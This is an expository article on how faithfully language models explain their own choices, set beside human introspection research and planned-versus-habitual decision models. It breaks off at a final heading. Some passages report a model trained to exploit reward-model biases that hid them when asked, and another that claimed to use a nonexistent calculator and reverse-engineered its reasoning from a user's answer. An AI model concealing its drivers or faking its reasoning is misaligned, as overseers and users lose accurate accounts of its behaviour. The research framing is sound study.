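# How reliably language models report what drove their choices

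## What is a model reporting when it explains a choice?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a vast amount of human writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It will also answer questions about itself, such as why it recommended one treatment over another. Anything a model writes about its own behaviour, tendencies or internal processing is a *self-report*, and a self-report that gives reasons for a particular answer or choice is a *self-explanation*. Engineers read self-explanations to find faults, and users read them to decide whether to rely on an answer. Both uses assume some link between the stated reasons and whatever produced the answer.

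In simple arithmetic, researchers have compared a model's explanation with the computation that produced its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two routes in parallel. One treats the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60 and arrives at roughly 92. The other deals only with last digits and works like a line in a memorised addition table, linking a number that ends in 6 and a number that ends in 9 to a sum that ends in 5. Together they give 95. In a conversational version of the problem, the researchers asked for the sum in one word, got 95, and asked how the model had arrived at it. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the sum in this version too and found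 the same two routes.

The reply is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 using something like a memorised table. But the trace shows no carrying, and the reply leaves out the rough estimate.

The tracing method could have missed some carrying, because it studies a simplified stand-in for the model, gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then captures only part of the computation. But the table entry it found does affect the model's predictions. In a text where the same 6-plus-9 entry helped to predict the year of a journal volume, the team replaced it with a 9-plus-9 entry, and the prediction moved from 1995 to 1998. Researchers have also found other models using methods that schools don't teach. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add by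 manipulating it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a model that solves several small sums in parallel, keeping only the remainder of each after division by a number such as 2, 5 or 10.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the model's schoolbook answer to two separate learning processes. The model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which were written by people who carried the one. It learns to add as training adjusts its internal numbers until it produces the right answers, and no text describes the resulting method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, gives the same account but qualifies it with "may".

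### How a model writes an answer, and then a reason

A model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. To produce the next token, it runs all the text so far through a stack of layers in what is called a forward pass. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) describes this as a pipeline from inputs to hidden representations to outputs. The numbers the model computes in the middle of the pipeline are its *activations*, and the output is a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called the temperature controls how random the pick is.

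A model can take intermediate steps within a single forward pass that don't appear in its output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found intermediate activity representing Texas, and when they replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". Texas was therefore a *driver* of the answer, meaning a factor that helped produce it, so that changing the factor would have changed the answer or its probability. Drivers can also be in the prompt, such as a hint or the order of the options.

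Models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, becomes part of the input to every later pass, so the steps in it can help determine the answer.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, stresses that an explanation given after the answer is a separate computation, a further run of the model over a text that now includes the answer. This run might draw on the same internal representation that drove the choice, or it might produce a plausible story from the question and answer alone, as a stranger with only the transcript could. Nothing in the way these systems work guarantees that the explanation draws on the original representation.

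A model could draw on activations from before its answer when it explains that answer, because its attention layers move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation as though the model had produced it. In the next turn, the model described the word as an accident. The researchers then repeated the conversation but added the activation pattern for bread to the model's processing of the text before that word, a technique they call *concept injection*. With the injection, the model described the word as intended. Its account of its own reply depended on activations from before the reply, at least in the more capable models and some of the time.

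### Before the choice, after it, and ahead of it

The reasoning a model writes before a choice may or may not be among the causes of that choice. Lindsey and colleagues found both cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out its steps, and a trace of its internal computation showed it taking the square root of 64, as the steps described. When a problem required the cosine of 23423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the trace showed only what looked like a guess. In another version of that problem, the user mentioned getting 4 by hand. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8 for the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's written reasoning changed to reach the new one.

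An explanation written after a choice cannot have caused it, but it can help predict the model's other answers about as much as a chain of thought written before the choice. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, collected both kinds of explanation for a set of yes-or-no questions and asked two language models, acting as judges, to predict how the original model would answer altered versions of each question. Chains of thought raised the weaker judge's accuracy by an average of 30.2 percentage points, and explanations written afterward raised it by 31.5. The stronger judge gained 14.9 and 15.6 points, respectively. Human participants also predicted better when they could read explanations.

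A third kind of self-report is a prediction of future behaviour. It is the easiest kind to check, because the model states what it would choose in some case and a researcher then presents that case. The prediction does not have to include reasons. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could predict itself correctly by simulating its own forward pass, which means running much the same computation it would run in the real case and reporting the result. Such a prediction would be correct but would carry no information about what drove the choice.

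### Three standards for a good report

The most that people ordinarily expect of an explanation is that it names the factors that drove the choice. An explanation that does this is *faithful*, whether or not it sounds plausible. Li and colleagues observe that a plausible explanation may bear no relation to the computation behind the decision, so plausibility is poor evidence of faithfulness. Testing for faithfulness requires changing the suspected factor and checking whether the answer changes. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, because most choices have several drivers and an explanation may name only some of them.

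A more practical standard is whether the explanation helps other people to predict what the model will do on similar inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a measurement. An observer, in their case another language model, sees a question and the model's answer, and predicts the answer to a closely related question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

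(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation adds 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, for a score of 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 0.11 to about 0.37. The explanations therefore helped observers predict the models' choices, but much less than a full account of the models' criteria would have. Roughly 5 to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one such case, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were swapped.

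The last standard concerns whether the report comes from *privileged access*, a route to facts about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person feels in themselves but others have to infer. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a process counts as introspection only if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is open to a third party without special knowledge. The limit on computation is needed because an outsider with enough computing power could in principle recompute anything the model computes. Singh and colleagues also require that the model represent something *about* its internal state, because a model that labels a film review as positive is reading its own activations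 too, and nobody calls that introspection. Whether models have privileged access at all is an empirical question (see "Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?").

An explanation can easily meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose a hotel-booking assistant always picks the hotel with the most guest reviews, but explains each pick by its closeness to the station. If the hotels near the station also have the most reviews, an observer who believes the explanation will predict most of the picks, even though it names the wrong driver. The observer would be wrong about a remote hotel by the airport that had the most reviews. If the assistant instead looks back over its last twenty picks in the conversation and writes that it seems to favour hotels with many reviews, its explanation is faithful and helps prediction. It doesn't show privileged access, because anyone could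 have worked it out from the same conversation. An explanation can also show privileged access without being faithful. The assistant might correctly report, from its activations alone, that it had registered the swimming pool, when the pool made no difference to the pick.

For the same reason, prediction scores depend on which cases the observer gets. Mayne and colleagues used real datasets and paired records that differed in at most two features. Hong and Roth altered their questions in several ways and found that the size of the gain depended on how the questions were altered.

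### Four ways of being right

A true self-report doesn't show how the model produced it. The model may have read an internal state. In another experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought", then added the activation pattern for text in capital letters. The model reported an injected thought about loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one.

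A model that correctly reports a fact about itself may have inferred it from visible text. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low setting, Gemini correctly answered that the temperature was probably low, because its responses had been consistent and not very creative. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because a causal chain runs from the setting through the text to the report. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* rejects the example because a third party could make the same inference, and tests by the same researchers support the objection. According to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, those tests found that a model's temperature reports follow the style of the text regardless of the actual setting,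 and that a different model given the same prompt and text does just as well.

A model's explanation can also draw on general knowledge of AI systems. A model may correctly write that the order of the options could have swayed it only because its training text includes research on language models. Models go wrong when they draw on knowledge about people in the same way. After writing a short poem about elephants, Gemini described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times. Comșa and Shanahan attribute this to mimicry of human self-reports. An explanation can also combine sources. The temperature estimate relied on both the visible text and knowledge of how temperature affects text.

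Finally, a model may be repeating a sentence it learned in training. Developers can teach it such a sentence by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is correct, but it would presumably write the same words if its architecture were different.

### Lying and lacking access

When a model gives a false explanation of its choice, it may have been able to report what drove the choice but written something else, which is what people ordinarily mean by lying. Or it may have had no access to what drove the choice and put together a sincere-sounding explanation from other information, which is called *confabulation*. People do this too ("How well do people know why they chose?"). The addition example looks like confabulation, because nobody had given the model a reason to hide its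 two routes.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such bias favoured poems with an extra closing verse about the poem itself. The training also penalised any mention of the biases, and the model did not disclose them when asked. A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversational format. Suppressing the bias-related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. So the model represented the biases and acted on them, and its training explains why it did not disclose them. This does not prove that the model could have described them, because the computation that produces its explanations may not be able to use an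 active feature.

The two failures need different fixes. Removing the penalty or rewarding candour might get a model to report a reason it is withholding. Neither would help a model whose explanations never draw on the computation behind its choices, so training would have to create that link.

It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript alone which failure has occurred. Eftekharizadeh placed a sentence before multiple-choice questions claiming that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The explanations attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of items in three of the four models tested, and in 6.4% in the fourth. Either the computation that produced the explanation never used the sentence, or it did and the explanation left that out. Attempts to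 determine which by intervening on activations were inconclusive in the main three models.

The pattern of errors can hint at why explanations mislead. In a task about predicting people's incomes, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations misled observers more often when a person's education or occupation changed, but no more often than usual when sex, race or age did. A model hiding a prejudice would probably show the opposite pattern. They conclude that most of the failures they saw came from models' difficulty in articulating how they use the features most relevant to the task. However, their models had no clear incentive to misreport, and they acknowledge that it is unknown how far the result applies to models that have one.

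## How well do people know why they chose?

Psychologists were comparing people's stated reasons with the causes of their choices long before anyone could do this with language models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. Other psychologists had already made this claim, but they based it on research into perception and memory. For example, someone who has just recalled their mother's maiden name usually can't say how they did it. Nisbett and Wilson wanted evidence about judgments and choices, which people readily explain when asked.

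### Stockings and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, perhaps because shoppers tend to hold off choosing the first things they see. When the interviewer asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer then asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly everyone said it had not.

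The researchers found the position effect by accident. In a planned experiment, they had 81 students memorise a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers in a later task. For example, the pair "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the word pairs doubled how often students gave the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

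When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this was real awareness, because the number of students who claimed an influence bore little relation to the number who had been influenced. No student claimed an influence on some answers, while on others the claims far outnumbered the estimated cases, by more than two to one at the most extreme.

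People also named causes that had no effect. In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

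### Shared theories and the observer test

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer "why" questions by judging what would plausibly cause such a response, based on theories they share with others in their culture. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may just be applying the general idea that people enjoy parties when they like the guests. Such answers are often right because the shared theories are often right. They are wrong when the real cause is something the theories leave out, such as the position of a pair of stockings on a table.

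If this is correct, an accurate explanation doesn't prove that a person has looked inward, because an outsider who knows the same theories should be able to guess the cause just as well. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed crediting people with awareness of a cause only when their reports are more accurate than the guesses of observers given a general description of the situation. This is an early form of the test for privileged access.

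To make the comparison, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre and varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then estimated how each detail had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how much someone's good looks would affect their liking for that person. The researchers calculated the actual effect of a detail by comparing the average ratings of readers whose file included it with those of readers whose file did not. The table gives correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

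| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where the culture has clear ideas about what should count, but the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Both groups were about equally wrong on the other three qualities.

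### Reasons for choices people did not make

These experiments compare groups, so they rarely show that any particular person's explanation was false. For example, 10% of students gave the intended answers without any prompt, so about half of the prompted students who gave them would probably have done so anyway. A student in that half who said "my mother uses Tide" may have been right.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individual explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then normally handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked for the reasons for the choice. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

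Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting every swap they picked out in an interview afterwards. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different, but did somewhat better when they had unlimited time to choose. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) later found it with jam and tea. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even for pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

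People who missed a swap explained why they had preferred the face in front of them. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those from trials without a swap. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had, which cannot have driven their choice. One participant, for example, cited a woman's dark hair after picking a blonde. Other explanations still fitted the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn-looking woman praised her smile.

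Johansson told The Digest, a publication of the British Psychological Society, that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed more swaps than they admitted because they felt awkward accusing an experimenter of a trick. In those interviews, the researchers described an experiment with swapped faces to people who had not reported any swaps. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed.

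Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people confabulate ordinary explanations too, since these sound the same as the false ones. Their experiment doesn't show whether they do. A person holding the face they chose may remember what drew them to it, while a person holding the wrong face has to make something up, and the two explanations could still sound alike. Confidence and detail are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is true, at least for quick judgments of this kind.

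### Objections to the 1977 paper

Nisbett and Wilson conceded several weaknesses in their studies. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The studies also could not show that people are never able to report their mental processes, because participants were questioned only afterwards, without being coached or warned to watch their own thinking.

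The comparison with observers also has a statistical weakness. Each reader saw only one version of the job applicant's file, so Nisbett and Bellows could not check her report against the spilled coffee's effect on her own ratings. If the coffee made some readers like the applicant more and others like her less, the average effect would be close to zero even if every reader had described her own reaction correctly. The correlations rest on only five details for each quality. Critics who reanalysed the study with different statistical tests concluded that the readers did have some access to their mental processes.

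*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that sceptics about introspection confuse a decision process with its causes. A shopper might correctly report that she compared four pairs of stockings and that the last one felt softest, without knowing that its position had made it feel that way. Her introspection may be accurate, but her explanation still isn't faithful, because it leaves out position, which helped drive her choice. Predicting what she will pick from a rearranged table requires knowing about the effect of position.

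### Weighing homes and films

The strongest evidence that people can report how they choose comes from decisions between options with several attributes. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 American adults in total. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two options, each described in a table of nine attributes. Two used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. Participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later.

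To check the descriptions, the researchers had to work out from the choices alone how each person had chosen. In the standard model of such decisions, a person gives every attribute a weight *w*, which here runs from −1 to 1, and adds up the weighted attributes to get a value *V* for each option:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here *x* is the option's score on an attribute. The chance of picking option A over option B then depends on the difference between their values:

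P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

β measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher value. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.5 higher than home B on size, 0.5 lower on kitchen quality and the same on everything else. Home A's value is then 0.275 higher, and with β at 4 the person would pick it about 75% of the time. The fitting procedure starts from the person's 100 actual choices and finds the weights that make those choices most probable.

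Many people don't weigh everything in this way, and earlier studies that assumed they did may have underestimated how much people know. Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts: deciding on a single attribute, counting all the attributes a person cares about equally, or considering which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Together with full weighing, the possible combinations give six methods. The researchers estimated how probable each method was for each person and used those probabilities to average the weights. In tests on simulated choosers with known methods and weights, the procedure identified the shortcuts correctly in more than 80% of cases and recovered the weights almost perfectly. Only 40% of the real participants used the full method.

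Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Around half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, so they only had to name it to be accurate. Without the people who relied on a single attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

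The remaining two studies used a harder version of Nisbett and Bellows's observer test. Each observer saw which option one earlier participant had picked in each of 100 choices, then answered the same questions about that person. The observers earned a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants had not. Even so, the observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes (roughly 0.63) and by 0.25 for films (roughly 0.32). Observers could infer a good deal from the choices alone, but the people who made them knew more.

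That advantage may come from theories people have about themselves that a stranger lacks, such as that they would hate a small home, rather than from introspection. If such theories explained the advantage, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, and observers should have done better when they resembled the person they were judging. Morris and colleagues found neither pattern, but they accept that this doesn't rule the explanation out.

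### Which processes can people report?

The studies of stockings and of homes asked about different influences, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be worst at reporting the mechanics of judgment, such as the order or position of the options, and also poor at reporting the surrounding context, another person's tone of voice, or events that did not happen. Morris and colleagues asked about labelled attributes in a table, which people had looked at 100 times while paying attention to how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected good reports there, since the influences were noticeable and plausible.

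Nisbett and Wilson's theory doesn't predict that people would do better than the observers. They knew of studies in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could partly report how they weighted information, and they attributed this to rules learned in professional training. But nobody teaches the public how much weight to give a film's dialogue. The observers presumably shared the general culture of the people they were judging and had seen every choice, yet they still did worse. Shared theories therefore probably don't fully explain what people can report about this kind of choice.

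Participants also reported some parts of a choice more accurately than others. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which combination of shortcuts they had used, well above the one in six expected from guessing but much less impressive than their knowledge of their weights. Morris and colleagues doubt that people could report the finer workings of a decision, such as how evidence builds up until it settles the choice. They also expect less accuracy where people have a motive not to know or not to say, as with social prejudice. People may also struggle to explain habitual choices, particularly those that rest on stored values learned from past reward ("What separates planned from cached choices, and which do language models make?").

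It is also unclear how far the good results extend to other everyday choices. In a student thesis on food choice, Farber (2026) found that only 12.9% of 471 participants correctly named the attribute that mattered most in their choices. Random guessing among the nine attributes would give about 11%. But each participant made just 27 choices, and simulations by Morris and colleagues indicated that accurately measuring how much weight one person gives each attribute takes a large number of choices, such as the 100 they used. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from poor estimates of the weights rather than poor self-knowledge.

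Accuracy also varied widely between individuals, from near perfect to worse than chance in the studies of homes and films. None of the trait measures that Morris and colleagues used reliably predicted it, including questionnaires on how much insight people believe they have into themselves.

Morris and colleagues think researchers should ask which parts of which processes people can report, and in what settings. They suggest changing how someone chooses in a way the person would not expect, for instance with a subtle visual cue, and then asking the person to describe the change. General theories about behaviour would be little help in describing it. Researchers can also compare reported and fitted weights in language models ("Can a model say how much weight it gave each attribute?"), and *Self-Interpretability* (2025) cites the human results as a reason to think that asking a model might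 work.

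## What separates planned from cached choices, and which do language models make?

Participants in the studies of homes and films compared options in a table. In many everyday choices, people skip the comparison and do what has worked before. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward, distinguish the two kinds of choice by the calculation behind them. *Model-based control* means working out the consequences of each action from a learned model of the environment. (Here, a "model" is a map of what leads to what, not a language model.) *Model-free control* means choosing by each action's stored value, which rises and falls with the rewards that follow the action. Planned and cached are common shorthand for the two.

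*Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing* (Melnikoff and Kurdi, 2025) gives the example of a driver who needs petrol. She usually takes exit 1, which leads to the cheapest station, but today she learns that the station off exit 2 has become cheaper. Model-based control favours exit 2 at once, while model-free control still favours exit 1 because she has never saved money by taking exit 2.

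### The two calculations

The simplest model-free rule updates the value of an action each time someone takes it:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between the reward the action produced and the reward the person expected from its stored value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves. The rule requires only the action that came before the reward and the size of the reward.

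Model-based control keeps a value V for each state of the world and an estimate P of how likely each action is to lead there. When two states, A and B, can follow an action, the action is worth

Q(action) = P(A | action) × V(A) + P(B | action) × V(B)

Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, fitted both calculations to people's choices. In their version, the map is also learned. After each trial, the estimated probability of the route just taken moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and the estimate for the other route shrinks by the same fraction.

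The classic test for telling planned from cached choices is *outcome devaluation*. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unappealing away from the lever, for instance by pairing it with illness, and returns the rat to the lever. A rat that works out the consequences of pressing will press less, because it no longer wants the food, whereas a rat that relies on a stored value for pressing will press as before, because that value hasn't been updated. The lever delivers no food during the test, so the rat can't learn the new value by experience. Rats are typically sensitive to devaluation at first and become insensitive after long training, at which point psychologists call the action a habit.

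### One trial of the two-step task

A devaluation experiment tests each animal only once. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw and colleagues (2011) devised a task for people that provides some evidence on every trial. A participant first chooses between two options, here called Left and Right. Left leads to state A 70% of the time and to state B the other 30%, and Right does the reverse. In either state, the participant then chooses between two more options, each of which may pay out. The chances of a payout drift slowly, so participants have to keep learning.

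A simplified version of the task, without the second choice, shows what each method predicts. Each state gives a reward of 1 or 0. Every value starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. A participant chooses Left, reaches state B by the rare route and gets a reward of 1.

The model-free value of Left rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, while Right stays at 0.5, so the participant should repeat Left.

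On the model-based calculation, the reward raises the value of state B to 0.75, and state A stays at 0.5. The two options are then worth:

Left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

Right is the more reliable way back to B, so the participant should switch. The table gives the same calculation for everything that can happen after choosing Left.

| Route and payment | Model-free values | Model-based values |
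|---|---|---|
| Common route, paid | Left 0.75, Right 0.50: repeat | Left 0.675, Right 0.575: repeat |
| Common route, unpaid | Left 0.25, Right 0.50: switch | Left 0.325, Right 0.425: switch |
| Rare route, paid | Left 0.75, Right 0.50: repeat | Left 0.575, Right 0.675: switch |
| Rare route, unpaid | Left 0.25, Right 0.50: switch | Left 0.425, Right 0.325: repeat |

The methods lead to different choices only after a rare route, so researchers measure how often a participant repeats the first choice after each of the four combinations of route and payment. The choices look model-free if only payment affects repetition, and model-based if the effect of payment reverses after a rare route.

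Left rises to 0.75 if the reward acts directly on the first choice, which is the case when λ, a parameter used by Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues, is 1. In general, the value of the first choice moves towards λ × reward + (1 − λ) × the stored value of the state reached. When λ is 0, Left moves towards the old value of B, which was also 0.5, so Left doesn't change on this trial and can gain only on a later visit.

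People's choices usually reflect both methods. The fitted equation multiplies each kind of value by a weight and adds the results, along with terms for preferring one option and for repeating the last choice. In the worked trial, Left's model-free value is 0.25 higher than Right's, while Right's model-based value is 0.10 higher than Left's. Ignoring the two extra terms, the participant would lean towards switching to Right only if planning had more than 2.5 times the weight of caching. Someone can therefore plan considerably and still repeat Left. "Left paid last time" would then be a faithful but incomplete explanation of the choice, because it omits the planning that favoured Right.

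### Are cached choices the unreportable ones?

There is a simple argument that planned choices should be easier to explain than cached ones. After a rewarded trial, the model-free value of Left is 0.75 whether the reward came at A or at B. Because the value doesn't show where the reward was, a report based on it alone could convey that Left seems good but not why. The model-based calculation could support a fuller explanation because it uses the facts that B just gave a reward and that Right usually leads to B.

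But the argument covers only what a person could learn from the stored value. The participant may also remember the last trial and correctly report that Left paid. That report would faithfully explain a cached choice, even though it doesn't come from the stored value.

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues tested how planning relates to knowledge people can put into words by giving participants a task without explaining its structure. Participants chose between two central circles, and each choice lit up a circle to the left or right, with its usual side lighting up 80% of the time. The side circle then paid money or didn't, and each side's chance of paying changed occasionally. The researchers told participants only that the arrow keys worked the screen and that a picture of a coin meant a reward.

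Among 67 healthy volunteers, choices in the first session depended strongly on whether the previous trial was rewarded, with no clear sign that the route to the outcome changed this effect. After three sessions of 300 trials each, only 10 volunteers showed model-based control. The researchers then explained the structure of the task to 41 of the others. In the next session, 21 of those 41 used model-based control, compared with 1 of the 16 who had not heard the explanation. Haste doesn't seem to explain the slow start, since only 3 of 20 people showed model-based control by the third session of a version with enforced pauses.

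A few sentences of explanation increased planning more than 900 trials of experience did. This fits the idea that planning draws on knowledge people can state, at least in a task this unfamiliar. But people who can state the structure may not always use it. Twenty of the 41 people who heard the explanation still showed no detectable planning, though many of them could presumably have repeated it. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also asked participants about the structure before explaining it, and describe the answers as dissociated from people's choices up to that point. Those who had answered correctly did rely more on planning after the explanation.

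Reaction times showed that participants had learned which circle was likely to light up, but this knowledge did not guide most of their choices. In the first session, they took about 399 milliseconds to press the second key after a common route and 514 after a rare one, yet their choices as a group showed no clear use of what they had learned. Reaction times and choices were still related, because participants with a larger gap in reaction time also tended to plan more, though a minority of participants seemed to produce this pattern.

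### Against a neat mapping

There are objections to treating planned choices as deliberate and cached choices as habitual. There are also objections to assuming that deliberate choices can be reported and habitual ones cannot.

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argued that much apparently cached behaviour is planning with an incorrect model of the task. When they gave participants fuller instructions and set the task in a story, choices became more model-based. A participant might believe, for example, that one of the first options is unlucky and spoils the payout whichever state follows. The plan would be sound given that belief, but the choices could look partly model-free. The participant might explain the choice by saying "that one is unlucky", which would sound like superstition but would be a faithful explanation.

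Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues doubt that this explains their own results. Feher da Silva and Hare's simulations of confused planners still produced a strong effect of the combination of route and payment, which was missing from the first session. Reward also influenced people's next choice from their very first trials, before they could plausibly have formed a mistaken map that imitated model-free learning. Three kinds of planner with false beliefs fitted the data worse than the standard models. The researchers accept that some people may have had wrong maps in later sessions, and that their evidence bears only indirectly on the original task, where participants receive extensive instructions.

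Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) proposed in *Habits without Values* that repeating an action strengthens the habit whether or not the action is rewarded. On this view, a habit stores no value, so it is a mistake to equate habits with model-free control. After the worked trial, the habit of choosing Left would be slightly stronger even if B had given no reward. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues found that their equations fitted better with a term for repeating the last choice regardless of reward, though such repetition can have causes other than habit. Hearing the task explained made this tendency stronger. The researchers suspect that participants were making a sensible inference, because they had just learned that the better side changed only occasionally.

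Someone could correctly explain a choice by citing past rewards if they acted on a stored value, but not if they acted on repetition alone. For repetition, the faithful answer would be "because I did it last time", which few people would offer as a reason.

Melnikoff and Kurdi challenge the view that planning must be deliberate. Many earlier researchers had drawn that conclusion from findings that working memory load and stress weaken model-based control and leave model-free control intact. But load can also disrupt automatic processes. For example, automatically reading a printed word normally interferes with naming its ink colour, and a memory load can remove that interference.

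The more serious evidence came from a design called *transition revaluation*. Participants learned that choosing one fictional social group led to one shape and then to points, while choosing another led to a different shape and a loss. They then watched the shapes swap outcomes, with neither group present. Only a chooser with a map of what leads to what can work out that the second group now leads to points. When asked to choose the group that would earn points, most participants chose the second. But their automatic evaluations, measured with a timed sorting test, still favoured the first. Earlier researchers took this to mean that automatic evaluation involves no planning.

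Melnikoff and Kurdi suspected that participants might instead have concluded from the first stage that one group was generous and the other harmful. A change made while both groups were absent would give them no reason to revise that opinion. The first experiment supported this account. In two further experiments, they altered the task to prevent such moral judgments, and automatic evaluations did reflect the new outcomes. The three experiments had 2,572 participants. An evaluation can therefore come to mind spontaneously and still depend on a map, so planning does not require deliberation. The experiments did not test whether people could explain where their evaluations came from, so they do not show which choices people can report.

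### Model-based behaviour from model-free training

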